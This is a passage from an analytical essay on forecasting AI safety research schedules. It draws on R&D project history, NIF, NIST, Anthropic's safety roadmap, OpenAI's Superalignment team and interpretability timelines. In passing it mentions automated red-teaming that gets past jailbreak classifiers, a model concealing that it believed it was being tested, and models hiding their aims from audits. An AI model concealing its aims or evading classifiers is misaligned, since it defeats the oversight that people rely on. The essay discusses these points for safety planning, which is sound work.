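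Before funding a project, some of the laboratories estimated its chance of technical success. Those estimates barely distinguished the projects that later succeeded from those that failed. This is a serious problem for the dead-end model, because *q* sets the highest confidence level a team can reach, and the team may have little idea what *q* is. If the audit team estimates *q* at 0.4, the company should also plan for 0.2 and 0.6. With one approach, the highest confidence level would be 80 percent if *q* is 0.2 and 40 percent if it is 0.6.

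Unsuccessful projects also overran their budgets by more than commercially successful ones did. Meadows and Marquis describe projects whose expected and actual costs "leapfrogged each other upwards" while the solution always seemed close. Their figures are for cost, but schedules can follow the same pattern. Each extension looks small, and each time the team applies the known-tasks model again.

The source of an idea was more informative than the staff's predictions. In one chemical laboratory, projects requested by customers cost 1.27 times their estimates, while those proposed by the laboratory cost 2.20 times theirs. Meadows and Marquis thought customers mostly asked for modifications to existing products, while researchers proposed harder problems.

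A study of 37 government-sponsored development projects compared those managed with PERT, the task-network technique that NASA abandoned in 1967, with those managed without it. Of the PERT projects, 40 percent overran, compared with 71 percent of the others. The difference could be partly chance, or better-run laboratories may have been more likely to use PERT, but it fits the idea that task planning helps when people know the tasks.

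### The National Ignition Campaign

Even a well-managed program can depend on a search. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laboratory in California, 192 laser beams heat a small gold cylinder. X-rays from its walls then crush a peppercorn-sized capsule of hydrogen fuel to try to ignite it. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010) gives the program's definition of ignition as a fusion reaction that releases at least as much energy as the lasers used to create it. This was an excellent milestone by the standards of the audit example, since anyone with the measurements could tell whether the team had reached it.

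The US government set up the National Ignition Campaign in 2005 to achieve fusion ignition. The original goal was to do so by the end of September 2010, but that same year JASON, a group of outside scientists, judged that unlikely. By April 2010 the campaign's completion date had slipped a year, to September 2012, and its cost had risen from $1.6 billion to more than $2 billion. Independent experts told GAO that the first ignition attempt, planned for late 2010, would probably fail.

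GAO criticized the campaign's weak management, but according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2011 Congressional Budget*, the campaign had a formal plan, many milestones, regular comparisons of work done with money spent, and a process for approving changes. With these controls, managers could tell whether the team had built an instrument or completed an experiment, but not whether the fuel would ignite.

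*External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarizes outside reviewers' views from the campaign's last months. They considered the laser, instruments and operations outstanding. But the fuel capsules didn't behave as predicted by the computer simulations, which indicated that the existing designs should ignite or at least heat themselves substantially. The main measure of progress stood at a tenth of its target. No reviewer thought ignition was likely by the end of 2012, though several expected it within a few years.

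The campaign ended on September 30, 2012, without ignition. In Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012), an official, Christopher Deeney, said the schedule had assumed the simulations would be a good guide. "We learned that was not the case," he said. Planners had treated ignition as a list of known tasks because the simulations seemed to show what those tasks were.

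Progress during the campaign was also a poor guide to the time left. In two years the team had got about a hundred times closer to ignition, and a factor of ten remained. At that rate it would have needed one more year, but it needed ten.

For much of that time nobody could tell whether the program needed more time or would never succeed. Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* says that in December 2012 the agency in charge reported "no compelling information" that its approach could not work, but the agency's head said it was too early to know. By May 2016 officials were more pessimistic. In a government report from that month, cited by AIP, a publisher of physics journals and news, they said the open question was whether NIF could ignite with its existing setup, not when.

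NIF reached ignition on December 5, 2022, when the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15. Counting from October 2005, the start of the campaign's first budget year, the schedule slipped by about 145 percent against the 2012 date and 243 percent against the 2010 goal. The largest slip among the 38 NASA missions in Prince's data was 116 percent.

A planner could conclude from this that persistence worked, and that a rule to stop whenever success looks doubtful might have ended the program in 2016. A planner could also draw the opposite lesson, that no reserve anyone would have approved in 2005 could have covered the delay. The government could keep going because, as GAO reported, missing the 2012 goal would have no immediate effect on its nuclear weapons program, although the consequences would grow with time. A company that needs an audit before a release is in a much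 worse position, so it needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the search.

### A competition that kept its dates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had more success scheduling a hard research problem. In 2016 it invited cryptographers to submit encryption and digital signature methods that could resist quantum computers, with a deadline of November 2017. It planned to spend three to five years on analysis and publish draft standards about two years later. NIST announced its first four choices in July 2022, published drafts for three of them in August 2023 and finalized those three a year later. The analysis took a little over four and a half years, near the end of the planned range, and the three drafts came sooner than planned.

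Finding a sound method can be as uncertain as finding a design that ignites, but NIST did not make its date depend on any particular method. It accepted 69 complete submissions and let outside researchers attack them for years. In 2022, researchers using ordinary computers broke Rainbow and SIKE, two designs that had survived several rounds. NIST could still issue its first standards because other candidates remained. If each of the 69 submissions had an independent 5 percent chance of being good enough, the chance that at least one was would have been 97 percent.

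NIST also had an easier kind of milestone, because many of the underlying ideas were years old by 2016 and the program was choosing among existing candidates more than waiting for a discovery. It announced a range of years, which is much easier to meet than a single date. NIST chose the standards on schedule, but as with alignment audits, a method that has survived every attack so far may still fail against a new one.

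An alignment team could copy part of this design. For example, choosing the best of six detection methods by month 12 is easier to schedule than inventing one that works by then. The company would still have to decide in advance what to do if the best one is not good enough.

### How much alignment work is engineering

Much alignment work looks like a list of known tasks. To improve a classifier that blocks harmful requests, a team collects examples of attacks, trains the classifier, counts what it misses and adds more examples. Scanning transcripts for incidents and generating training conversations are similar. Staff can see how much work remains, and extra people or computing usually help. Anthropic met its jailbreak goal early, which shows that at least some safety work with a target date can finish ahead of schedule.

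One reason to call alignment a search is that its central questions are still open. Nobody has a method known to detect every concealed aim in an advanced model, or to show that good behavior in tests will continue in untested situations. A team can list experiments that might help, but it can't list the tasks that lead to an answer, because nobody has reached one. Bowman also doubts that researchers would know they had succeeded. If so, alignment is harder to schedule than ignition was, because the search has no clear stopping point.

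People on the engineering side can reply that a company only needs enough evidence for the next release, which several imperfect tests may provide without answering these questions completely. This is a reasonable way to turn part of a search into known tasks, but it changes the milestone to finishing a set of tests, and the company will still have to judge how much those tests miss.

Engineering work can succeed while the research goal remains unmet. In the blackmail experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, training improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) had the same problem on a larger scale when its laser exceeded its design power but the fuel would not ignite.

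It seems wrong to apply one model of durations to the whole field. Most milestones a company would be willing to set a date for are probably engineering, but their value for safety often depends on a search whose finish date nobody can reliably predict.

### Sorting milestones

Planners at a US Navy laboratory faced a milder version of this problem in the 1970s. Martin and Johnson (1977), in *Contingency Approximation in Milestone Setting for Navy R and D Activities*, proposed to start from the shortest time in which a group could do the work, *a*, because experienced managers can estimate that fairly well. The planner then adds a contingency factor, *k*, from the group's past projects:

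expected time = (1 + *k*) × *a*

The audit's shortest time is 9 months, so a factor of 0.61 would give its median of 14.5. Martin and Johnson had hoped to calculate such factors from a large sample, but secrecy and the complexity of the projects limited their data. More usefully, they distinguish work that a group does regularly from work that is new to it. Regular work develops a fairly stable factor, but managers have to estimate the factor for new work from scratch and revise it often.

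Even familiar work needs a schedule reserve. In one case, a group wrote software for a weapons system, following the pattern of several earlier programs. A purchasing rule delayed the work by about seven weeks, and coding errors and equipment faults caused more delays, but the group still delivered on the date first agreed. In another case, outside partners got the deadline moved up because earlier software had turned out so well. This left the group no time for its main tests, and the system failed its trial run.

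Martin and Johnson also tested a way of forecasting a project's finish date from its weekly progress, using equations from radar tracking. On a project planned for 70 days, the forecast rose to 94 days in week six, then fell as the work sped up. The project finished on day 80. The method can be useful when a team can measure how much of the work is done. In a search for a solution, the team may be no closer to finding one after 60 percent of its ideas have failed.

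These cases suggest a few signs by which a planner can sort milestones:

| Model | Signs | What the plan needs |
|---|---|---|
| Known tasks | Someone has done similar work; staff can list the remaining steps and agree on how much is done | A percentage uplift based on past slip |
| Search | The method has worked somewhere, but the team doesn't know which version will work here; one failed trial says little about the next | A wide range of dates and several attempts at once |
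| Possible dead end | Nobody has made the method work, or everything depends on one untested assumption | An estimated chance of failure and a second approach that doesn't share the assumption |

People outside the team should do the sorting. JASON doubted NIF's date seven years before the campaign ended, and the experts in Marshall and Meckling's study separated modest advances from ambitious ones, though they may have known how the projects turned out. The team can help by naming the assumption that would do the most damage if it were wrong, which for NIF was the accuracy of the simulations.

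Large milestones often need splitting into parts before they can be modeled. In the hypothetical audit, the scenarios and the records search are known tasks, so a triangular distribution is a fair model for each. The interpretability tool may be a dead end, with the same 40 percent chance of failure as before. Since the audit needs all three parts, its chance of passing can't exceed 60 percent, however much reserve the company adds.

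The company could fund a second, independent way of detecting concealed aims and run it alongside the first. If the durations of the scenarios and the records search also vary independently, the audit would have a 70 percent chance of being ready by month 20.5, but only a 17 percent chance of being ready for the planned release in month 15.

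## The record of dated safety goals at AI companies

AI companies have postponed some of their dated safety goals, redefined others and abandoned a few, but a measure of schedule slip would count only the postponements. For example, a company whose audit has only a 17 percent chance of being ready for a release could avoid reporting a delay by keeping the date and changing what counts as an audit.

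### Anthropic's Roadmap

Most of the public record comes from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, misuse and policy as well as alignment. Anthropic introduced it in February 2026 as part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in a revision that also dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause. Anthropic archives former goals with their earlier wordings, target dates and the reasons for each change. The archive partly serves as a formal baseline, because readers can still measure a delay from the original date.

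Seven goals have both a date and an outcome. All dates below are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Goal | Set | Due | Stated confidence | Outcome | Change of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one to three ambitious security projects | Feb 19 | Apr 1 | High | Two chosen, recorded Apr 2 | None |
| Report on data retention | Feb 19 | Apr 1 | High | Done Mar 29 | None |
| Policy roadmap | Feb 19 | Jul 1 | Not stated | Recorded as done Jul 8 | None reported |
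| Constitution and alignment assessments | Feb 19 | Oct 1 | Moderate, but high for some parts | Retired Oct 19 | Less testing on misaligned models than intended; one check stopped |
| Automated red-teaming | Feb 19 | Jan 1, 2027 | Moderate | Done Oct 6 | Published comparison covers biological weapons only |
| Mock secure environment, phase 1 | Apr 2 | May 15, later Sep 30 | Not stated | Done Sep 30 | Physical controls left out |
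| Provable inference prototype | Apr 2 | Sep 30 | Not stated | Done Sep 30 | Renamed and broadened |

Anthropic finished five of the seven dated goals by their original dates or within about a week of them. It postponed one by four and a half months and retired another.

The six completed goals have a median slip of about 1 percent and a mean of about 49 percent. The mock secure environment accounts for almost all of the difference, much as four projects account for most of NASA's delay. The retired goal has no slip figure.

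These numbers look better than the NASA record, but several of the goals were easy to schedule. Staff can choose projects or finish an internal report by a given day if managers insist. The red-teaming goal is a better test, since Anthropic called it "a research problem".

Anthropic measured its jailbreak goal for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, against its reward program. The company built an automated system to get past its classifiers, the models that screen conversations for dangerous content, and compared it with submissions to the program between April 20 and September 11. The comparison paired each of eight questions with each of three generations of classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests ran for weeks or months.

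Anthropic finished this work in 229 days instead of the planned 316, or 28 percent ahead of schedule. Unlike the invented audit, this goal had the advantages of a technical approach that Anthropic already expected to work, a human standard to beat, and classifiers to test on. The original goal also covered chemical weapons, but the published comparison doesn't show that the system does equally well there.

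The confidence ratings are less useful than they could be. Both high-confidence goals finished on time or a day late, while the two moderate ones had opposite outcomes. For the alignment goal, Anthropic had moderate confidence in the parts of its assessments that used interpretability and high confidence in the rest. By October, all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, included interpretability evidence. But Anthropic admitted falling short in testing its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, which seems to belong to the high-confidence part.

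Words like "moderate" also make a forecaster's accuracy hard to measure. If Anthropic had written "60 percent" instead, readers could eventually check whether about 60 percent of the goals given that probability succeeded.

### Keeping the date by changing the goal

Anthropic planned the mock secure environment as a very small trial of how its work would run under extreme security, with isolated networks and tightly limited remote connections. Phase 1 was an inventory of the necessary components and a first analysis of costs and timelines. On April 2 Anthropic gave itself 43 days for this phase, but on May 5 it moved the deadline to September 30, extending the plan to 181 days. That is a slip of 321 percent against the original date, though it disappears if the new date is used as the baseline.

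Anthropic's reason for the delay was that the same resources would do more for safety in a broad upgrade of its security, not necessarily that the work had become harder. An estimate of research time alone would miss this kind of delay, so planners should probably add a discrete risk that staff will be moved to another project.

When the new date came, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components". It had gone beyond making the inventory by building prototype environments and running work in them to measure the loss of productivity. But it had not focused on the physical security controls in the project's description, "in favor of other work". Phase 1 didn't strictly require those controls, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the result was complete. In May the company had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but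 by October it planned to run some systems in isolated environments in the near future.

The provable inference project had no recorded delay. It aimed to prototype a way to sign a model's outputs so that staff could prove which weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, had produced them. This would make it easier to catch an attacker who secretly replaced the model. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its production systems and now signs all its internal model traffic. It also renamed the project "inference verification" because the old name suggested a narrower approach than it thought necessary. Moving from proof to high assurance may be sensible engineering, but it lowers the standard, and outsiders can't tell from the announcement by how much.

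The alignment goal changed twice. In February, Anthropic promised to update the public version of Claude's constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July, it changed the start of the 90 days to the deployment of a model trained on the updated text. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it can give the company more time, because it trains and deploys a model after rewriting the constitution.

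Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the due date, on October 19, saying it wanted to reflect on which goals work best for alignment. It had kept the constitution public and up to date, and it had reported alignment assessments for every model it assessed. It had also started checking whether its training data fitted the constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Testing on deliberately misaligned models had gone ahead, "though not as extensively as we had intended".

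That testing matters for the company's wider argument. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout their behavior. For one supporting claim, which rests on its experience with adversarially designed training, it says only "somewhat unlikely". More tests might have justified a stronger or weaker claim. The Roadmap's alignment section now has no dated goal, apart from the continuing 90-day rule for the constitution.

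A company can also write a goal that is almost impossible to miss. After finishing its data-retention report, Anthropic had six weeks either to publish a new goal or to announce that it wouldn't. On May 5 it announced that it wouldn't, because it had begun a major project on data retention and thought other internal processes would keep that work moving. By January 15, 2027, it will either publish a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. Such goals ensure that people get an answer by a certain day, but meeting them is weak evidence that the company can forecast research.

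The policy roadmap was open to interpretation in another way. Anthropic had promised "a set of ambitious policy proposals" by July 1, and on July 8 it said it considered its Advanced AI Framework to fulfill the goal. No outside test could settle whether the framework was ambitious enough. In October Anthropic replaced the goal with two narrower ones, the proposal on pace and another on giving independent evaluators deeper access.

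Anthropic says in the Roadmap that it will try to avoid making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". Its stated reasons are about priorities, better approaches or time to reflect, not an inability to do the work, and they may all be accurate. But a company can describe most missed goals as a change of priorities. If a safety technique isn't ready when a dangerous capability arrives, it can't be used, whatever the reason for the delay.

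The invented audit shows how much a small change of wording can hide. Its milestone requires the method to find 29 of 29 planted faults by month 12. Suppose the company lowers the pass mark to 25 of 29 and keeps the date:

| Pass mark | Chance that a method with a 95% catch rate passes | Lowest catch rate a pass supports, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 29 of 29 | 23% | 90% |
| 25 of 29 | 99% | 71% |

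The team is now almost certain to pass if its method is good, and the schedule shows no delay. But the company can no longer rule out that the method misses more than a quarter of the faults.

One remedy is to record separate completion dates for the reduced version of a goal and for its original scope. If an audit due in month 12 passes the easier test on time and the original one in month 18, its slip is zero by the first measure and 50 percent by the second. The next project's reserve should be based on the second figure. A goal that the company retires should stay in the record as unfinished rather than be dropped from the average.

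### Limits of the record

Seven goals are too few to establish a success rate. If they were independent and equally difficult, five successes in seven would be consistent with a long-run rate from about 29 to 96 percent. The goals also come from one company over eight months.

The completed goals are also mostly the short ones. Of the eight goals that Anthropic set in February, three are still open. It plans to have largely automated investigations of attacks and comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development by January 1, 2027, and to finish the broad security upgrade by July 1, 2027. These goals had some of the longest schedules, so the record could look considerably worse, or somewhat better, in a year. The security upgrade will count as a success if Anthropic achieves "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, which leaves room for judgment. In October, Anthropic expanded that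 goal to include security for its data centers and computing platforms.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacts parts of the Roadmap to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees, the board and the trust that helps govern the company can see the full version. The public page can also contain mistakes. In May, Anthropic listed September 15 there as the new date for phase 1 of the mock environment, although its change log gave September 30. It didn't correct the mistake until late July.

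Anthropic also grades itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the policy behind the Roadmap "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He mainly objects that Anthropic can change its goals at any time and decides for itself whether its safety arguments are strong enough, so the arrangement depends on trust.

This criticism is fair, though an archive that records less testing than planned is better evidence than a list of successes. Outside review could help, provided the reviewers are free to publish. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's misalignment argument for METR, the company had the right to veto or redact their review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, they assessed the risk argument, not whether the company had met its Roadmap goals.

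Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, don't seem to have published lists of dated safety goals and outcomes comparable to Anthropic's. That makes Anthropic's record unusually useful but hard to put in context, because delays can't be measured at organizations that don't publish target dates.

### Four years to solve superintelligence alignment

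In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a new team to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. That puts the deadline in July 2027. OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said success was not guaranteed.

The plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to run it on the rest of the problem. To align the first version of this system, the team would develop a training method, validate the resulting model, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether the team's techniques could detect them. OpenAI gave no dates for these steps, so nobody could have said after a year whether the team was on schedule.

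A footnote partly defined success by requiring a solution to include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety communities. It's good that this left the judgment to outsiders, but it isn't a test that anyone could run on a particular day. By the standards of the previous section, the project was a search that could have failed to find a solution.

In May 2024, a little over a fifth of the way through the four years OpenAI had set for its Superalignment team's goal, both of the team's leaders resigned. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved those who remained to other work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never got close to the computing power OpenAI had publicly promised. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

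OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, over the next four years. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the second schedule, OpenAI could have given almost nothing to a team that lasted less than a year and still kept its promise.

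OpenAI had something like NASA's headquarters reserve. Teams could request extra "flex" computing between quarterly budgets, but according to Kahn's sources, senior managers routinely rejected this team's requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes struggled for computing and found it increasingly hard to do its research. Five of the sources said access had worsened after November 2023. That month the other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had voted as a board member to fire the chief executive, and he later lost influence. Another source said the problem had existed from the start.

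OpenAI's leaders answered Leike's criticism by saying that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theoretical work for future ones. Leike's team had produced some results, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. More safety researchers left that summer. Fortune (2024) named eight, including the OpenAI cofounder John Schulman.

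Someone could still solve the problem by July 2027, so it is too early to record a slip for this goal. The case shows that extra months help a team little if it can't get the computing it needs. A plan for the invented audit should therefore state how much computing the team will get each quarter and who can take it away. OpenAI has since set separate dates for automating AI research.

### Interpretability by 2027

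Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

The same essay also gives a slower forecast, in which Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. The two statements are compatible if the first describes a less complete tool, or if the first is a stretch goal and the second is what Amodei expects. Either way, a planner who needs a dependable tool should use the later dates. The essay doesn't define "most" or specify which problems count, and "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year.

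As of December 2026, interpretability is used in real audits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool made from two language models. The first turns the numbers inside a model into a written explanation, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that explanation. If the reconstruction is close, the explanation has probably captured some of what the model represents.

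Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a benchmark that required AI agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it.

This is real progress towards the 2027 target, but it doesn't establish that the tool catches most problems. Researchers would need to test it on a broad set of faults and measure the catch rate, and no such figure seems to have been published. Amodei's essay gives a sense of how much work remains. Researchers had found over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more.

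Lindsey's team at Anthropic has turned to more practical work and now tries to catch misbehavior that a model doesn't mention and to trace its causes. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar shift, partly because they were "disappointed by the amount of progress" from more ambitious work, their own and others'. They found that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites a case from Anthropic's work on test awareness in which a simple way of adjusting a model's internal activity worked better than complex methods.

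A more practical agenda could make the 2027 target easier to reach, since catching problems doesn't require understanding everything. It could also make the target easier to redefine, since a team might detect most of the faults in a benchmark and declare the goal met. This history gives little reason to lower the estimated 40 percent chance that the interpretability tool in the hypothetical audit is a dead end.

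### From first paper to production

A technique that works in a paper may need much more work before a company can use it on every conversation. Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers are a recent example. *Constitutional Classifiers* described the first version in January 2025. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues presented what they called a production-grade system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

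The first version already blocked attacks well in tests, but it increased computing costs by 23 percent and refused 0.38 percent of exchanges in production. Both problems limited its use. Further testing had also revealed new ways around it.

Fixing those weaknesses initially raised the cost further. Cunningham and colleagues switched to a classifier that checks a model's answer together with the user's request, which cost about 50 percent more to run than the previous generation. They then had a cheap classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. Finally, they added linear probes, simple formulas that detect signs of harmful content using numbers the model has already computed. The finished system cost less than a fortieth as much to run as the classifier they had first switched to, and roughly 1/27 as much as the previous generation. It flagged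 0.05 percent of traffic.

The last figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system runs on real traffic without affecting users. The lag from the first paper to this system was about 12 months. The lag to first use may have been shorter, because the safeguards Anthropic had in place by February 2026 used its initial classifiers as their minimum standard.

Other techniques give very different answers:

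| Technique | First paper | Use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | January 2025 | Production-grade version, January 2026 | About 12 months |
| Linear probes | 2016 | Part of the same system, January 2026 | Nine to ten years |
| Natural Language Autoencoders | May 2026 | Audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 | Use came before the paper |

Cunningham and colleagues trace linear probes to a 2016 paper. For much of the time since then, there were no large chatbots with jailbreak problems to use the probes on, so the long lag doesn't mean that engineers needed a decade to make the probes work.

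Natural Language Autoencoders and the training methods described by Kutasov and colleagues show the opposite pattern. Anthropic had adopted those training methods before it published them. Researchers at the company that trains the model can try a technique in an audit while they are still writing it up. An outside team can't do this without access, so it should expect a longer wait. A tool is also easier to use in one audit, where experts can check odd results by other means, than on millions of conversations.

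The hypothetical team planned a paper in month 10 and a pass on the new model two months later, in month 12. If the audit method took as long as the classifiers did, it would be ready in month 22. NASA's record for projects at readiness level 4 implies a similar figure, 21 months, although the agreement may be a coincidence. Both figures exclude work that never succeeded, so they are probably too low for a team that doesn't yet know whether its method will work.

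## Comparing the safety date with the capability date

An audit that takes 21 months may finish in time or far too late, depending on when the models that need it appear. So far the audit team has compared its finish date with fixed dates, such as the release planned for month 15. But nobody can know the capability date in advance, so it needs its own probability distribution.

For the invented audit, the capability date is the day the company first has a model that can hide its aims from the checks already in use. (The model planned for month 15 may or may not be that capable.) The company guesses that this day is 24 months away. The estimate for the audit is 21 months, based on NASA's record at readiness level 4. The team therefore has only slightly better than even odds of being ready first, despite the apparent three-month reserve.

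### The chance that safety comes first

The lognormal distribution is a convenient choice for both dates. A duration is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. Such a duration can't be negative, and it is as likely to be more than double its median as less than half. Lichtenberg found that real project durations came close to this shape. The chance that the safety work finishes first is then

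P = Φ( ln(m_c ÷ m_s) ÷ √(σ_s² + σ_c² − 2ρσ_sσ_c) )

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| P | Chance that the safety technique is ready before the capability arrives | To be calculated |
| m_s | Median time until the safety technique is ready | 21 months |
| m_c | Median time until the capability date | 24 months |
| σ_s | Spread of the safety time (the standard deviation of its logarithm) | 0.5 |
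| σ_c | Spread of the capability time, measured the same way | 0.6 |
| ρ | Correlation between the two logarithms, from −1 to 1 | 0, then 0.5 |
| ln | Natural logarithm | |
| Φ | Share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value | |

About two thirds of outcomes lie between the median divided by e^σ and the median multiplied by e^σ, which is roughly 13 to 35 months for the audit and 13 to 44 months for the capability. The audit's σ of 0.5 is invented, but the forecasting errors in Lichtenberg's contractor projects imply similar values, about 0.5 for development and 0.6 for basic research.

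Safety comes first when the capability time is longer than the safety time, or equivalently, when the logarithm of the capability time minus the logarithm of the safety time is above zero. That difference also follows a bell curve, with mean ln(m_c ÷ m_s) and standard deviation equal to the square root in the formula. The formula gives P, the share of this curve above zero.

With independent dates, ln(24 ÷ 21) is 0.134 and the square root is 0.781. Dividing gives 0.171, and Φ(0.171) is 57 percent.

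The dates may not be independent. A chip shortage would slow both kinds of work, as would a delay to a model that safety researchers need for their experiments. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the square root shrinks to 0.557 and the chance that the audit finishes first rises to about 59 percent. Correlation raises the chance here only because the audit has the earlier median. If the audit's median were later, correlation would lower the chance, because events that delay the capability would also delay the audit.

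The 21-month figure comes from an average slip, but the formula uses it as a median. If 21 months is the mean, the median is 21 × e^(−0.125), or about 18.5 months, and the chance for independent dates rises from 57 to 63 percent.

A larger correction in the opposite direction is needed because the formula assumes that the audit method will eventually work. If there is a 40 percent chance that its interpretability tool will never work, and the 21 months applies only if it does, the chance of being ready first falls from 57 to 34 percent.

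The 57 percent also doesn't measure how late the audit would be in the other cases. In about a quarter of all cases, the audit takes at least one and a half times as long as the capability, and in about one in seven it takes at least twice as long.

### What 80 percent would take

The gap between the medians must be much larger than three months to raise the chance far above even. In the table, the two dates are assumed to be independent, and one median stays fixed while the other moves.

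| Chance that safety comes first | Capability median needed (audit at 21 months) | Safety median needed (capability at 24 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21.0 months | 24.0 months |
| 70% | 31.6 months | 15.9 months |
| 80% | 40.5 months | 12.4 months |
| 90% | 57.1 months | 8.8 months |

For an 80 percent chance that the audit is finished before the capability arrives, the median time to the capability would have to be about twice the median time to the audit. The team's 12-month estimate for the audit would meet this requirement only if it were a true median, and the record of similar projects suggests that it isn't. If the two dates had a correlation of 0.5, a median of 15 months for the audit or 33.6 months for the capability would be enough.

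A company can easily overstate its chance of being ready in time if it treats the expected capability date as a fixed deadline. The audit's 80 percent date on these inputs is month 32. If such a company also expected the capability in month 32, it would report 80 percent confidence, but the true figure would be about 70 percent because the capability could come early.

Better estimates would hardly help either. If the team studied its plan thoroughly enough to halve its own spread, from 0.5 to 0.25, its chance of being ready first would rise only from 57 to 58 percent. Almost all the improvement has to come from finishing sooner or from a later capability date.

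Companies have some control over the capability date. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists news reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model over safety and self-improvement concerns, with a 14-day waiting period, and that OpenAI backed a slower pace without giving specifics. Moving the capability median back by 14 days would raise the audit's chance of finishing first by about one percentage point. Raising that chance to 80 percent through delay alone would take more than 16 months, which a company is unlikely to accept while its rivals continue.

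### What forecasters expect

The 24-month capability median is invented. Published forecasts differ by more than two decades, partly because they describe different events, so they don't provide a single figure to replace it.

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Their methods put the AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

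In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It now aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates for a broader event. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a median of 2047. Including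 the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' forecast would reach 50 percent in the mid-2050s.

The last column of the next table shows what each forecast date would mean for the invented audit if work began in December 2026. It uses the forecast date as the capability median and keeps the same spreads as before.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Kind of date | Chance the audit is ready first |
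|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | "As soon as early 2027" | Earliest plausible date | Not a median |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Likely, without a slowdown | 24% at most |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company aim | 33% |
| Expert panel | AI that outperforms professionals in non-physical work | 2050 | Median, if it happens by 2100 | Over 99% |

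A planner could therefore justify almost any reserve by choosing a forecast. If 2050 is right, the team needs no reserve for this purpose, and if 2027 is right, no plausible reserve is enough.

The wording of a forecast explains some of the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a large survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Even with a single definition, framing the question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

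The audit is concerned with a different event, a model learning to hide its aims. That might happen long before a model could replace a research team, let alone outperform accountants and lawyers at their jobs. The team has to judge how the ability it worries about relates to the one in the forecast, and its answer could easily shift the capability date by a year.

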